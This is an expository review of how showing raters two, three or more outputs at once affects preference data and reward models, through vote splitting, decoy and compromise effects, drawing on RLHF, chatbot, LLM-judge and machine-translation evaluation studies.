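
The best-known objection to IIA came from the economist Gérard Debreu in 1960. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) gives a version in which half of all travellers prefer a red bus and half prefer a blue one. A second company then starts running red buses, and travellers don't care which company they use. Under IIA, the odds between any two buses stay at one to one, so each bus would get a third of the passengers. The share of people on red buses would rise from a half to two thirds, although nobody has changed their mind about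 colour. The blue bus would far more plausibly keep its half, with the two red buses getting a quarter each.

Vote splitting occurs when two similar options divide the votes of the people who like that kind of option, as when two similar candidates run against a third in an election. Suppose 60% of raters like answers with citations, 40% like answers without them, and raters choose at random between answers of the kind they like. If two of the three answers have citations, each gets about 30% of the votes, and the answer without citations wins with 40%, even though it would lose a pairwise comparison with either of the others by 60% to 40%.

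| Answers on the screen | Each cited answer | Each uncited answer |
|---|---|---|
| One cited, one uncited | 60% | 40% |
| Two cited, one uncited | 30% | 40% |
| One cited, two uncited | 60% | 20% |

When raters who like citations split their votes evenly between two cited answers, an uncited answer can come first even though it loses to each of them in a pairwise comparison. A cited answer can then win only if more than two thirds of raters like citations.

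These raters might have good reasons for liking citations. Vote splitting doesn't depend on careless reading, so the wrong model could come first even if every rater read every word.

When Sparrow searched, two of the three answers had citations, so vote splitting counteracted any tendency among raters to choose cited answers by default. When Sparrow didn't search, only one answer had citations and vote splitting favoured it, so researchers can't rely on vote splitting to correct for that tendency.

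Vote splitting also has less effect when the similar answers differ in quality. If every rater who likes citations picks the better of the two cited answers, that answer keeps all 60% of the votes. Sparrow had more training than the two reference models, so it presumably kept more than half of the supporters it shared with them. Vote splitting should distort results most when researchers compare two almost equally good versions of a model, which is also when they most need an accurate result.

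### Choosing by elimination

In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed elimination by aspects, a theory of choice that allows for vote splitting. In this theory, a person picks one feature, with important features more likely to be picked, and drops every option that lacks it. The person repeats this with other features until one option is left. A feature that all the remaining options share doesn't eliminate any of them.

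Suppose a rater sees an evaluated answer E and a reference answer A, which both cite a source, and a reference answer N, which doesn't. The rater considers four features, with weights that add up to 10:

| Feature | Weight | Answers that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Cites a source | 3 | E and A |
| Explains clearly | 2 | E |
| Gives an example | 1 | A |
| Is short | 4 | N |

The rater starts with the source 30% of the time, which eliminates N. E then beats A two times in three, because a clear explanation has twice the weight of an example, so E wins 20% of all cases this way and A wins 10%. E also wins the 20% of cases in which the rater starts with clarity, for a total of 40%. A wins 10% + 10% = 20%, and N wins the remaining 40%.

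If the rater sees only E and N, E wins 5/9 (56%) of the time. Adding A turns this lead into a tie, because A takes votes mainly from E, the other answer with a source. A would win half of its pairwise comparisons with N, but it gets only half as many votes as N when E is also shown.

The theory also reasonably describes how evidence might affect a rater who isn't simply choosing by default. A rater who looks for a source first will reject an uncited answer such as N, even if it is excellent. The rater's choice still helps to show which cited answer is better if they then compare the explanations in E and A, but not if they toss a coin.

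Tversky's theory and IIA make different predictions about the effect of adding a copy of an existing option. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested these predictions in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* They used a commercial AI model that gives a probability to each option on a list to label texts, such as messages from bank customers. In cases where the model gave substantial probability to both the right label and a wrong one, they added a paraphrase of the wrong label.

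| | Right label | Wrong label and its paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Before adding the paraphrase | 66% | 34% |
| After, as IIA predicts | 49% | 51% |
| After, as elimination by aspects predicts | 66% | 34% |
| After, as measured | 64% | 36% |

The right label kept nearly all of its probability, as Tversky's theory predicts. But the paraphrase got only about a third, instead of half, of the probability it shared with the original wording, so the model didn't treat the two as fully interchangeable. Human raters might well behave similarly with two answers that are alike but not identical, though this experiment can't establish that.

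### When a reward model learns from split votes

Vote splitting also affects training, because most reward models assume IIA. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this using the same numbers as above. If 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and a screen shows two answers of that kind and one of the other, the choice probabilities are 30%, 30% and 40%. The K-way formula fits these by scoring the less popular kind 0.29 higher (the natural logarithm of 4/3). With one answer of each kind, it would correctly score the popular kind 0.41 higher.

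Training then makes the chatbot write more of whatever scores well. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, 60% of people liked one kind of answer, and the chatbot wrote that kind 80% of the time before training. Training on enough pairwise data made it write the popular kind consistently, but training on comparisons with more answers made it consistently write the kind that only 40% of people liked.

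Xu and colleagues prove when this happens for large datasets. Let $\zeta$ be the share of the chatbot's answers that are of the popular kind, and $K$ the number of answers on the screen. Among screens that show both kinds, the average share of popular answers is:

$$F = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^K}{1 - \zeta^K - (1-\zeta)^K}$$

With three or more answers, training favours the less popular kind if $F$ is larger than the share of people who prefer the popular kind. With two answers, a screen that shows both kinds always has one of each, so $F$ is 50% and training favours the kind the majority prefers. With four answers and $\zeta$ at 80%, $F$ is 66%, so a 60% majority loses. A chatbot that already writes mostly popular answers is more at risk, because several of them appear on the same screen and split the vote.

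The proof assumes that people are indifferent between answers of the kind they like. To test whether the problem also occurs with real text, Xu and colleagues trained reward models on answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5's answers were short, and GPT-4's usually added some background. They used two training sets of 800 comparisons each. Each comparison in the first set had one answer from each model, while each in the second had three answers from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5.

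GPT-4 also simulated the human annotators. Its instructions called for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. Whether it had two answers to choose from or four, it chose one from GPT-4 about 70% of the time. The reward model trained on pairs predicted the preferred answer in about 70% of new pairs. The one trained on sets of four was right less than 50% of the time, which is worse than chance.

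Three similar answers that split 70% of the votes get about 23% each, while the lone GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. The reward model therefore scores GPT-3.5's answer higher than each of the other three.

The experiment demonstrates vote splitting well but is weak evidence about how often it distorts results. Xu and colleagues present results for only one question, although they say that other questions gave similar results, and every four-answer comparison included three answers from GPT-4. Real annotators would probably have preferred some of those three answers to others, which would have reduced the vote splitting.

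Xu and colleagues suggest that turning each choice into several pairs might be more robust, though they warn that this could have other flaws. It doesn't help in the 30/30/40 case. Out of 100 votes, each of the 60 for a cited answer produces one pair in which a cited answer beats the uncited one, while each of the 40 for the uncited answer produces two pairs in which it beats a cited one. The uncited answer therefore wins 80 of the 140 pairs that match it against a cited answer, or 57%, whereas raters who saw only two answers would have chosen it 40% of the time.

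Showing equal numbers of each kind of answer works better. Sparrow's developers also split larger comparisons into pairs, but most of their training comparisons had two answers with evidence and two without. Each vote then produces two pairs that compare an answer with evidence to one without, whichever kind wins, so a 60–40 preference remains 60–40 in those pairs. Their 6,034 three-answer comparisons couldn't be balanced this way, but they were a small part of the data.

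### Later remedies

One solution is to use a model that doesn't assume independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use a correlated probit model, which represents how much people like each option as a bell curve and allows the curves to be correlated. If someone likes one cited answer more than the average person does, the model can predict that they will like another cited answer too, and that the two will therefore compete for the same votes.

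They prove that pairwise comparisons can't reveal these correlations and that choosing the best of three can. Suppose three answers split the votes 50–50 in every pair. If people's tastes for the three are unrelated, each should get a third of the votes when all three appear together. If two of them are copies, each copy should get about 25% and the other answer about 50%. Only the three-way votes differ between these cases, so only they show which answers are substitutes. This advantage of three-way comparisons has nothing to do with how carefully people read.

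Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested the method on people's preferences for sushi, jokes and films. Training on best-of-three choices usually predicted preferences better than training the same model on pairs. But it rarely beat the ordinary formula that assumes IIA by more than a point or two of accuracy, apparently because some options were simply more popular than others. They didn't test the method on chatbot answers.

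Similar answers can also distort the results when raters see only two at a time. Suppose that X is an uncited answer, Y is a cited one, and Z is a worse version of Y. Of the raters, 60% rank them X, Y, Z and 40% rank them Y, Z, X:

| Answer | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

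X beats both of the others, but Y has the highest average win rate. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the standard way of training a reward model ranks options by average win rate when every pair is compared equally often. This method would therefore rank Y first. If Z were removed from the data, it would rank X first, even though no rater had changed their opinion of X or Y.

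A simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) produced a reversal of this kind. With two options, standard training almost always chose the one that the majority preferred, but adding a third made it switch to the other of the original two. The paper proposes replacing standard training with a maximal lottery, a voting rule that assigns probabilities to the options so that no other option, or mix of options, would be expected to beat the result by majority vote. This rule chose the majority's favourite in both cases.

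Procaccia and colleagues keep the usual formula but give less weight to answers that resemble others in the data. An answer's weight is the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset, so two near-copies share roughly the weight that one would have had alone. They tested this on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to simulate annotators who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. Adding near-copies to the data changed the topic that the standard reward model scored highest from romance to art, but barely changed the weighted version's scores.

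This experiment also used one question and simulated annotators, and Procaccia and colleagues say that real answers to the question might not divide so neatly into topics. The method also needs a good measure of similarity. For citations, the measure would have to treat two differently worded answers as alike because both quote a source, which a general measure of textual similarity might not do.

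Companies could raise their models' ranks on public leaderboards by entering near-copies. In simulations from *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), entering a single clone could raise some models by about eight places on average on some leaderboards, such as the one for coding. The models that gained most had scores close to those of many rivals, so a tiny rise in score moved them past several. The gain was much smaller on the main text leaderboard. An alternative ranking method reduced the average gain to about zero, though a few models could still rise by up to two places.

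Some newer reward models still assume IIA. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds an option to reject every answer but keeps the assumption. It calls this a tolerable approximation and notes that correlated answers would need a richer model.

### A worse answer that helps a similar one

A third answer can take votes away from an existing one by splitting the vote. Most theories of choice, including Tversky's, hold that adding an option can never make an existing one more popular, but *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) reports an exception.

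The decoy effect is a shift of choices towards an option after a third option clearly inferior to it is added. The first two options each have an advantage over the other. For example, one phone might cost $130 and have a quality rating of 40, and another might cost $350 and have a rating of 60. The researcher then adds a decoy that is worse than one of them in every respect, but not worse than the other in every respect. A $400 phone with a rating of 55 fits this description, because it is more expensive and lower in quality than the $350 phone but higher in quality than the $130 one. Hardly anyone should want the decoy, yet adding it can make people choose the $350 phone more often.

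One explanation is that the decoy gives people a reason to choose the option that beats it. Buyers may struggle to decide whether better quality is worth another $220, but they can easily see that the $350 phone beats the $400 one. Similarly, a rater who finds it hard to choose between a cited and an uncited answer could pick the cited one because it beats a worse cited answer on the same screen.

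The Sparrow evaluation came close to providing such decoys. When Sparrow searched, raters also saw an answer from the reference model that always searched. Raters judged that model's answers plausible and supported less often than Sparrow's, so its answer would often have looked like a worse version of Sparrow's. When Sparrow didn't search, the other reference model's answer could have been the decoy, because that model also answered without evidence and lacked Sparrow's extra training. In both cases, a decoy effect would have made Sparrow's preference rate higher than in pairwise comparisons. This is speculation, since it can't be checked from the published results, but the bias would be hard to notice because it would favour the model people expected to win.

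Researchers disagree about how much the decoy effect matters outside the laboratory, as Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) note in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin were among those who reported failures to replicate it. Huber and colleagues replied that the effect is reliable when researchers keep the main features of the original design.

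The disagreement is mostly about those features. The critics found that the effect appears when numbers describe every quality, as when a toaster oven scores 7.2 for durability and 5.5 for ease of cleaning. It typically doesn't appear when people taste a drink or judge a hotel room's quality from a photo. Both sides could be right about their own experiments, but *Persistence or decay of strategic asymmetric dominance in repeated dyadic games* cites evidence of the effect in real purchases, in shops and online.

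Chatbot answers seem more like the hotel photos than the toaster ovens. A rater has to read two answers to find out that one is worse in every respect, and may not agree with the researchers that it is. This suggests that decoys should have little effect on chatbot ratings, but an experiment with documents indicates otherwise.

### Decoys among documents

Eickhoff (2018) tested decoys in *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, a study of online workers who judge whether documents are relevant to a search topic. The workers ranked three documents from most to least relevant. One was relevant and another was not. For some workers, the third was a decoy that resembled the irrelevant document but matched the topic even less well. For the rest, it was an irrelevant document unlike either of the others. The study used 150 such sets, drawn from web pages, news stories and medical articles.

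Workers ranked the irrelevant document first 12% of the time when it appeared with the unrelated document and 35% of the time when it appeared with the decoy. The decoy was similar to the irrelevant document, so vote splitting should have lowered the second figure. The decoy must therefore have raised it by more than any vote splitting lowered it.

This is the most relevant evidence on decoys for chatbot ratings, because the workers read ordinary text and compared three items. However, the effect is surprisingly large and comes from one experiment. Eickhoff didn't include a condition with only two documents, so the result shows how the two kinds of third document differ, but not the effect of adding a third. Another possible explanation is that two similar documents led workers to think the topic was about whatever those documents had in common. Similarly, a chatbot rater could see the same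 wrong date in two answers and take it as confirmation, which might be a bigger problem than an ordinary decoy.

Eickhoff then collected judgements on 4,500 pairs of topics and documents. When workers ranked documents in sets that included decoys, the labels based on their first choices matched experts' labels 71% of the time, compared with 79% when workers judged one document at a time. Some of this gap may come from ranking three documents instead of judging one, rather than from the decoys. The errors also affected the evaluation of search engines, as rankings based on the decoy labels agreed less well with the experts' rankings in all eight tests.

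Raters who know little about a subject may be more vulnerable to decoys. *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024) reports that people with less knowledge of a topic tended to give higher usefulness ratings to the document that the decoy was meant to help. They might just rate all documents more generously. If they don't, experts would be a better choice for three-way comparisons because they know the subject, which also seems to make them better at judging citations.

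### The answer in the middle

A third option can make people favour another option without being worse than it. In the compromise effect, which Simonson described in 1989, people become more likely to choose an option when a new one puts it in the middle. Suppose an employer is choosing between two nurses. The first has three years' experience of making clinical decisions and six of patient care, and the second has six and three. A third applicant with one year and eight puts the first nurse between two extremes. The employer may then favour the first nurse as the safe choice, although the third applicant has more experience of patient care than either of the others.

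An answer can fall in the middle on how much evidence it gives, though not on whether it gives any. If a rater sees answers with no citations, three citations and ten, the one with three may seem like a sensible balance. If an answer with 20 citations replaces the uncited one, the answer with ten is in the middle instead. Length works the same way, so a model that writes medium-length answers could benefit from appearing alongside a terse reference model and a wordy one.

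Shuffling the answers on the screen doesn't remove this effect, because an answer's position doesn't change its length. Researchers could instead change the reference models and see whether the ranking of the evaluated models changes. If a model does well only when compared with one terse model and one wordy one, its score depends partly on the choice of reference models.

Changing the third answer could also separate vote splitting from the decoy effect, which can mask each other because they shift votes in opposite directions. Researchers could show raters a cited answer and an uncited one, then add a second cited answer that is either about as good as the first, when vote splitting should be strongest, or obviously worse, as the decoy effect requires. If the first cited answer's votes fell relative to the uncited answer's in the first case and rose in the second, both effects would be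 present, and the average of the two cases could look as if IIA held.

### Language models as judges

Developers often replace human raters with language models, which may have similar biases. Valkanova and Yordanov asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between two job candidates, then added a decoy who resembled one of them but was worse in both qualifications. They tested six occupations, with the candidates in every order. The decoy made GPT-3.5 more likely to choose the similar candidate in all six occupations, and GPT-4 in five. Warning the models about decoys didn't remove the effect. GPT-4 also showed strong signs of a compromise effect.

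Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) got mixed results in *Instructed to Bias*, where language models chose between products such as phones and frying pans. Adding a decoy meant to help the expensive product made one version of the Mistral model 24 percentage points more likely to choose that product, but an early version of GPT-3 became 15 points less likely to choose it. Vote splitting would produce such a fall, but so would choosing more or less at random, because the model would pick each product less often when there were three.

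These are old models choosing from lists of numbers, the setting most favourable to decoys. Rajput and colleagues used a 2026 model and ordinary text, and found no decoy effect. Adding a label similar to the wrong answer took probability from that answer and raised the odds of the right one by about 10%. The odds between the same two labels also changed more and more as the list grew from two options to 255, even when the extra options had nothing to do with the text.

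Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label made the scores almost independent of the other labels. But choosing the highest-scoring label was then 8.7 percentage points less accurate than showing the model the whole list. Seeing the other options had distorted the model's probabilities but had also helped it find the right answer.

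## Experiments that varied how many outputs raters see

No published study seems to have compared raters' judgments of the same chatbot answers shown in twos and in threes. The closest experiment, which Zouhar and colleagues reported in July 2026, comes from machine translation. Professional translators judged Japanese translations of English texts, seeing one, two, three or four at a time.

The translators marked the errors in each translation and scored it from 0 to 100, but did not pick a winner. The results therefore show whether a third output makes judgements faster and more consistent, but not whether it changes which output people choose. Also, no translation had a feature like a citation that another lacked.

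### One to four translations on the screen

Nine translation systems and a human translator each translated 38 documents, a mix of news stories, social media posts and narrated videos. Zouhar and colleagues included two translations of each document twice to check whether people scored them consistently. Each participant saw all 12 versions of a document in one format, such as four screens with three translations each. A second set of translators repeated the experiment.

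| Translations on the screen | Seconds per passage | Disagreement with each other | Disagreement with themselves | Ranking stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 0.802 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 0.813 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 0.797 |

The times are for judging one translation of one passage. Disagreement is the average gap, in points, between two scores for the same translation. Stability measures how closely a ranking of the systems based on part of the data matches the ranking based on all of it, where 1 is a perfect match.

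Showing raters three translations at once gave the best results for speed, agreement between raters and stability. Individual raters were most consistent in their own judgments when they saw four. Most of the time saved came from adding a second translation, probably because raters could then read the English text once and judge two versions of it. Adding a third saved less than two seconds more.

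Disagreement fell from 19.0 points with two translations to 17.0 with three. The drop is probably real, since the 99% margins of error are about one point each. But raters contradicted themselves more with two translations on the screen than with one or three, and the ranking was less stable with two than with one. There is no obvious reason for this, so the advantage of three over two may partly reflect something odd about the two-translation results.

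The best number of translations to show also depended on the type of text. The figures for social media posts don't fit the pattern that Zouhar and colleagues report for all three types. For these posts, people took 55.7 seconds per passage with three translations, about as long as with one, compared with 39.2 seconds with two and 42.7 with four.

Some of the improvement in agreement could come from raters using less of the scale. Scores for two translations on different screens differed by 22.2 points on average when raters saw one translation at a time, and by 17.8 when they saw three. Closer scores produce smaller disagreements in points, even if raters agree no better about which translation is best. Zouhar and colleagues found that the overall spread of scores was similar in every format, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

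The human translation had the fifth-highest average of the ten when people saw one translation at a time, and the third-highest when they saw three or four together.

Better instructions reduced disagreement between raters nearly as much as adding two more translations did in the main study. In a smaller study with different translators and one translation on the screen, Zouhar and colleagues compared their new form with an older one. The new form had clearer guidelines, a detailed tutorial and a description of what each range of scores meant. With it, disagreement fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, and the time per passage rose from 151 to 167 seconds.

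### The effect of neighbours

Zouhar and colleagues showed each system's output alongside different translations, so they could estimate how much the other translations affected its score. A translation scored about half a point lower when it appeared with stronger ones. The largest of their six estimates was 1.4 points, when the screen showed three translations. Similarity to the other translations lowered scores by only 0.2 points on average, and a translation's position on the screen also made little difference.

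Half a point out of 100 is small, but the top two systems were only 0.6 points apart in the three-translation format, so a system that always appeared beside strong rivals could drop in the ranking. Zouhar and colleagues chose the neighbours at random, which spreads this disadvantage over all the systems.

These effects are tiny compared with the decoy effect in Eickhoff's study of documents. Eickhoff designed his decoys to mislead people, whereas the translations were ordinary. The tasks also differ. A person who scores each translation can give two of them nearly the same mark, but when a person has to pick a winner, a small shift in opinion could change the whole vote.

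### Five-way rankings in translation contests

The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation, now a conference but still known as WMT, runs an annual contest in which people judge competing translation systems. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* that judges scored fluency and accuracy on five-point scales in 2006. From 2007 they ranked five translations at a time, because this gave better agreement.

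Ranking five outputs shows which output a judge prefers in each of the ten possible pairs, but *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011) found that the rankings from the 2010 contest were less reliable than they appeared. One judge twice ranked a set in which two systems had produced exactly the same Czech sentence. The judge ranked the two copies second and fifth the first time, and fifth and fourth the second time.

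Judges agreed less on longer sentences. With the easy comparisons against the human translation excluded, agreement was reasonable only for sentences of up to ten words, and the median sentence had 20. Bojar and colleagues advised the organisers to show fewer outputs at once or split long sentences. Showing fewer outputs is a sensible suggestion, but they inferred it from the effect of sentence length and didn't test it.

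Comparing two systems directly gave no clearer a result. Six people, including the main author of each system, judged 63 sentences without knowing which system had translated which. In the 378 judgements, they preferred one system 125 times and the other 118 times, called both fine 25 times and called both wrong 110 times. All six gave the same verdict on only 24% of the sentences. The two systems were close in quality, which would make them hard to separate in any format, but the result suggests that not every inconsistency should be blamed on the number of outputs shown.

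The 2010 data also show that similar outputs can gain from a ranking. The contest's official score counted a tie as a success for both systems, so systems that resembled each other and often tied gained credit. One system beat or tied its rivals 65.6% of the time and another did so 62.1% of the time, but the second had more outright wins, 49.4% to 45.0%. If judges had picked a single winner, vote splitting would have hurt the similar systems instead. The effect of similarity therefore depends on how the organisers treat ties.

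Bojar and colleagues also counted how often each system ranked first in its set, alone or tied. This put the systems in nearly the same order as counting all the pairwise comparisons. They point out that judges who only had to mark the best translations would need considerably less time. A full ordering of each set may therefore not be worth the extra effort if the goal is to rank systems.

In 2016 the contest gave each translation a single score from 0 to 100. According to Song and colleagues, this method is reliable when each translation receives at least 15 judgements, but as the systems improved, good human translations began to score below machine ones. From 2021, experts marked individual errors instead. The low scores for human translations fit the results from Zouhar and colleagues, in which a human translation also did worse when people saw one output at a time.

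### Scoring or sorting several at once

In *RankME*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) tried to combine the advantages of comparison and scoring. They asked online workers to judge sentences that three systems had written from structured data. Some workers used an ordinary six-point scale. Others scored each sentence against a reference sentence with a fixed score, so a sentence twice as good would get double the number. In the third method, called RankME, workers scored the systems' sentences relative to each other.

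The table shows how well workers agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 mean almost none.

| What workers judged | Six-point scale | Score against a reference | Outputs scored together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, alongside other questions | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Quality, as a separate task | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Naturalness, alongside other questions | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Naturalness, as a separate task | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

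Scoring the outputs together gave the best agreement when workers judged one criterion at a time. When they judged all the criteria in one task, it barely improved agreement on naturalness and produced lower agreement on quality than the reference method. Separating the questions raised agreement on quality from 0.10 to 0.68 in RankME, a far larger gain than any from changing the method. For informativeness, or whether a sentence gave all the facts it should, the ordinary scale already produced high agreement.

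This suggests that raters need a clear question more than they need extra outputs. A chatbot rater who has to weigh accuracy, style and evidence in one vote is more like the workers who judged all the qualities at once, though those workers gave each quality a separate score.

The organisers of a contest for such systems then used RankME with five outputs on the screen. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018) reports 4,239 five-way rankings for naturalness and 2,979 for overall quality. Each set of rankings produced a clear winner, but could not reliably separate the next 13 systems for naturalness or the next 11 for quality.

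In best–worst scaling, a person sees several items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst instead of ranking them all. If the person picks A as best and D as worst, then A beats B, C and D, and B and C beat D. The two picks settle five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of B and C unknown. With three items, two picks give a full ranking.

*Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compared the two methods on 3,207 English words and short phrases. Online workers either rated how positive each one was on a nine-point scale or picked the most and least positive of four. The researchers collected over 64,000 responses with each method, then split each set randomly in half and compared the rankings from the two halves. The correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. Best–worst scaling reached 0.95 with about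 30% as many responses as the rating scale.

The advantage of best–worst scaling over the rating scale was greatest for awkward phrases. For positive phrases containing a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 with best–worst scaling and 0.17 with the rating scale. When the same worker rated a term twice on the scale, the two ratings differed 37% of the time.

The comparison somewhat favours best–worst scaling. Kiritchenko and Mohammad counted one judgement of four terms as equal to one rating of a single term, though it involves reading four times as much and making two picks. They didn't measure the mental effort of either task. The extra reading hardly matters for single words, but four chatbot answers could take several minutes to read. The experiment also compared four items with one, so it can't show that four are better than two.

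### One translation against two

Song and colleagues had professional translators rate translations both singly and in pairs. The same three people judged each translation in three ways. They marked errors in it alone, marked errors in two translations side by side, and said which of the two was better or that they were about equal. The texts were news stories, translated from Chinese into English and from English into German.

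People marked errors much more consistently when they saw two translations side by side. When two Chinese–English systems made the same mistake, people marked it in the same place in both translations 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately, and 68% if they saw them together. For English–German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. Consistency also improved, though by less, for systems whose translations were never shown together, perhaps because people had learned what to look for.

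The third method is the most like a chatbot vote, and it improved agreement the least:

| Method | Agreement, Chinese–English | Agreement, English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors in one translation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Marking errors in two | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choosing the better of two | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The scale is Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Song and colleagues suggest that raters who only choose between translations must weigh accuracy and style in their heads, while marking errors makes the reasons for a decision clearer. Choosing is about a third cheaper than marking errors in single translations, and it ranked the Chinese–English systems in the same order.

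Seeing two translations may also help people find errors. In a sample of 50 passages from one Chinese–English system, Song and colleagues found many accuracy errors that people marked when they saw two translations side by side but missed when they saw the translation alone. Zouhar and colleagues' translators, by contrast, marked fewer errors per passage when they saw translations side by side. The two studies used different languages and forms, so their results are hard to reconcile.

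Timing could also account for some of the improvement that Song and colleagues attribute to the format. Raters marked the single translations in 2023 and did the side-by-side work in 2024, so they had an extra year of practice before seeing pairs. This also weakens the comparison of costs. It does not weaken the finding that raters agreed less when choosing a winner than when marking errors, because they did both of those tasks in the same year.

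### Pairs and single ratings in conversation

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test with chatbots in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*. They compared Facebook's BlenderBot with three closely related models: the same model without a minimum answer length, a much smaller model, and one trained on Reddit posts but not further trained on conversations.

The researchers used pairs in two ways. In the first, a worker chatted and chose between two possible replies at each turn, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply, as in the Sparrow evaluation. In the second, workers compared two finished conversations. Other workers chatted with one model at a time and rated each reply, then the whole conversation. The table shows how often BlenderBot won when workers judged which model they preferred:

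| BlenderBot's opponent | Pairs, by turn | Pairs, by conversation | Single ratings, by turn | Single ratings, by conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, shorter answers | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Smaller model | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| No conversation training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

Smith and colleagues expected BlenderBot to be the best of the four models, so they treated a higher win rate for it as a sign of a more sensitive method. No method was the most sensitive in every comparison. Choosing between replies was best at detecting the weakness of the model without conversation training, perhaps because workers in the middle of a chat notice when a reply makes no sense. Single ratings were slightly better at distinguishing the large model from the small one.

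The by-turn columns slightly exaggerate the difference. To separate the models as far as possible, Smith and colleagues dropped the opening turns and counted which model won most of each conversation. When every turn is counted equally, BlenderBot won 80% of the choices against the model without conversation training, not 93%.

The length result is the most relevant to citations. BlenderBot's longer answers won 55% to 58% of the time when workers rated one model alone, but 74% to 77% when they compared two. Smith and colleagues suggest that seeing the answers side by side made the difference in length much more obvious. If so, showing raters two answers together can increase the influence of a feature they can see at a glance. Sparrow's developers feared this would happen with evidence.

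Workers often explained their choice with words like "information" and "detailed", so they may have valued what the longer answers contained rather than their length. In that case, seeing the answers in pairs helped them notice a real merit. The study can't separate the two explanations. A method that rewards length for its own sake would also look sensitive here, because the expected winner wrote longer answers.

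None of these comparisons included a third answer. If seeing two answers together makes raters notice a difference in length, seeing three might do so too, unless two of them are equally long.

### How much work a larger set saves

The usual argument for larger sets is that they are more efficient, because one vote for the best of three answers settles two pairs, which would otherwise take two pairwise votes. Timings from Zouhar and colleagues give a rough idea of how long larger sets take. The table multiplies their time per translation by the number of translations on the screen, then shows how many pairs a person would settle with different methods.

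| Outputs on the screen | Time per passage, all outputs | Pairs settled by picking the best | By picking the best and worst | By ranking all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111 seconds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 161 seconds | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 237 seconds | 3 | 5 | 6 |

If choosing took as long as scoring, picking the best of two outputs would take 111 seconds per pair, compared with 81 seconds with three outputs and 79 with four. A third output is therefore worth adding, but a fourth saves almost no more time. Asking raters to pick the worst as well would reduce the time with three outputs to 54 seconds per pair. Sparrow's raters could have ranked all three of their answers with one more click, plus the time needed to decide between the two they had not chosen.

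These savings are overestimated because they are calculated as if each pair were independent evidence, but a rater who misreads the winning answer gets both of its comparisons wrong. In simulations, Haak and Schaer (2025), in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, found that pairs taken from ranked lists gave worse results than the same number of direct comparisons.

Haak and Schaer simulated the task of ordering 1,000 texts by how biased they were. Three rounds of ranking lists of ten were as accurate as 24 rounds of pairwise comparisons and took an eighth of the work. They assumed that ranking ten texts takes as much work as five pairwise comparisons, which is plausible for a language model. The simulated errors depended only on how close two texts were and on fixed biases, so the simulated judges didn't become more careless with longer lists.

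Voting on more than two outputs at once is most developed for images and videos. *K-Sort Arena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where people see four outputs from different image or video generators and either pick the best or rank them all. The paper's main result comes from a simulation of 50 models, in which its system needed 716 comparisons to settle on a correct ranking. The older Elo method, a rating system from chess, needed 11,692, or 16.3 times as many.

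Only part of that gain comes from showing four outputs. The new system also tracks how uncertain each model's score is and chooses which models to match instead of pairing them at random. When Li and colleagues changed only the number of outputs, showing four produced the right ranking about twice as fast as showing two, and showing six brought little further improvement.

A method that is twice as fast needs half as many votes, but each vote involves twice as many outputs, so people would look at the same total number of outputs. For pictures, this may still save time, since a person can take in four at a glance and vote once. With written answers, most of the work is reading, so halving the number of votes might save very little time.

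Li and colleagues justify having raters compare four outputs at once by arguing that people can judge images and videos more quickly than text. They claim that picking the best of four is three times as efficient as a pairwise vote, but they count only clicks and ignore the time raters spend looking at the outputs.

Li and colleagues collected more than 1,000 votes from professors and graduate students who work on image and video generation, and used them to build leaderboards. They didn't ask a comparable group to vote on pairs, so the study provides no evidence from people that four-way votes produce the same ranking sooner than pairwise votes, or that people judge four outputs as carefully as two.

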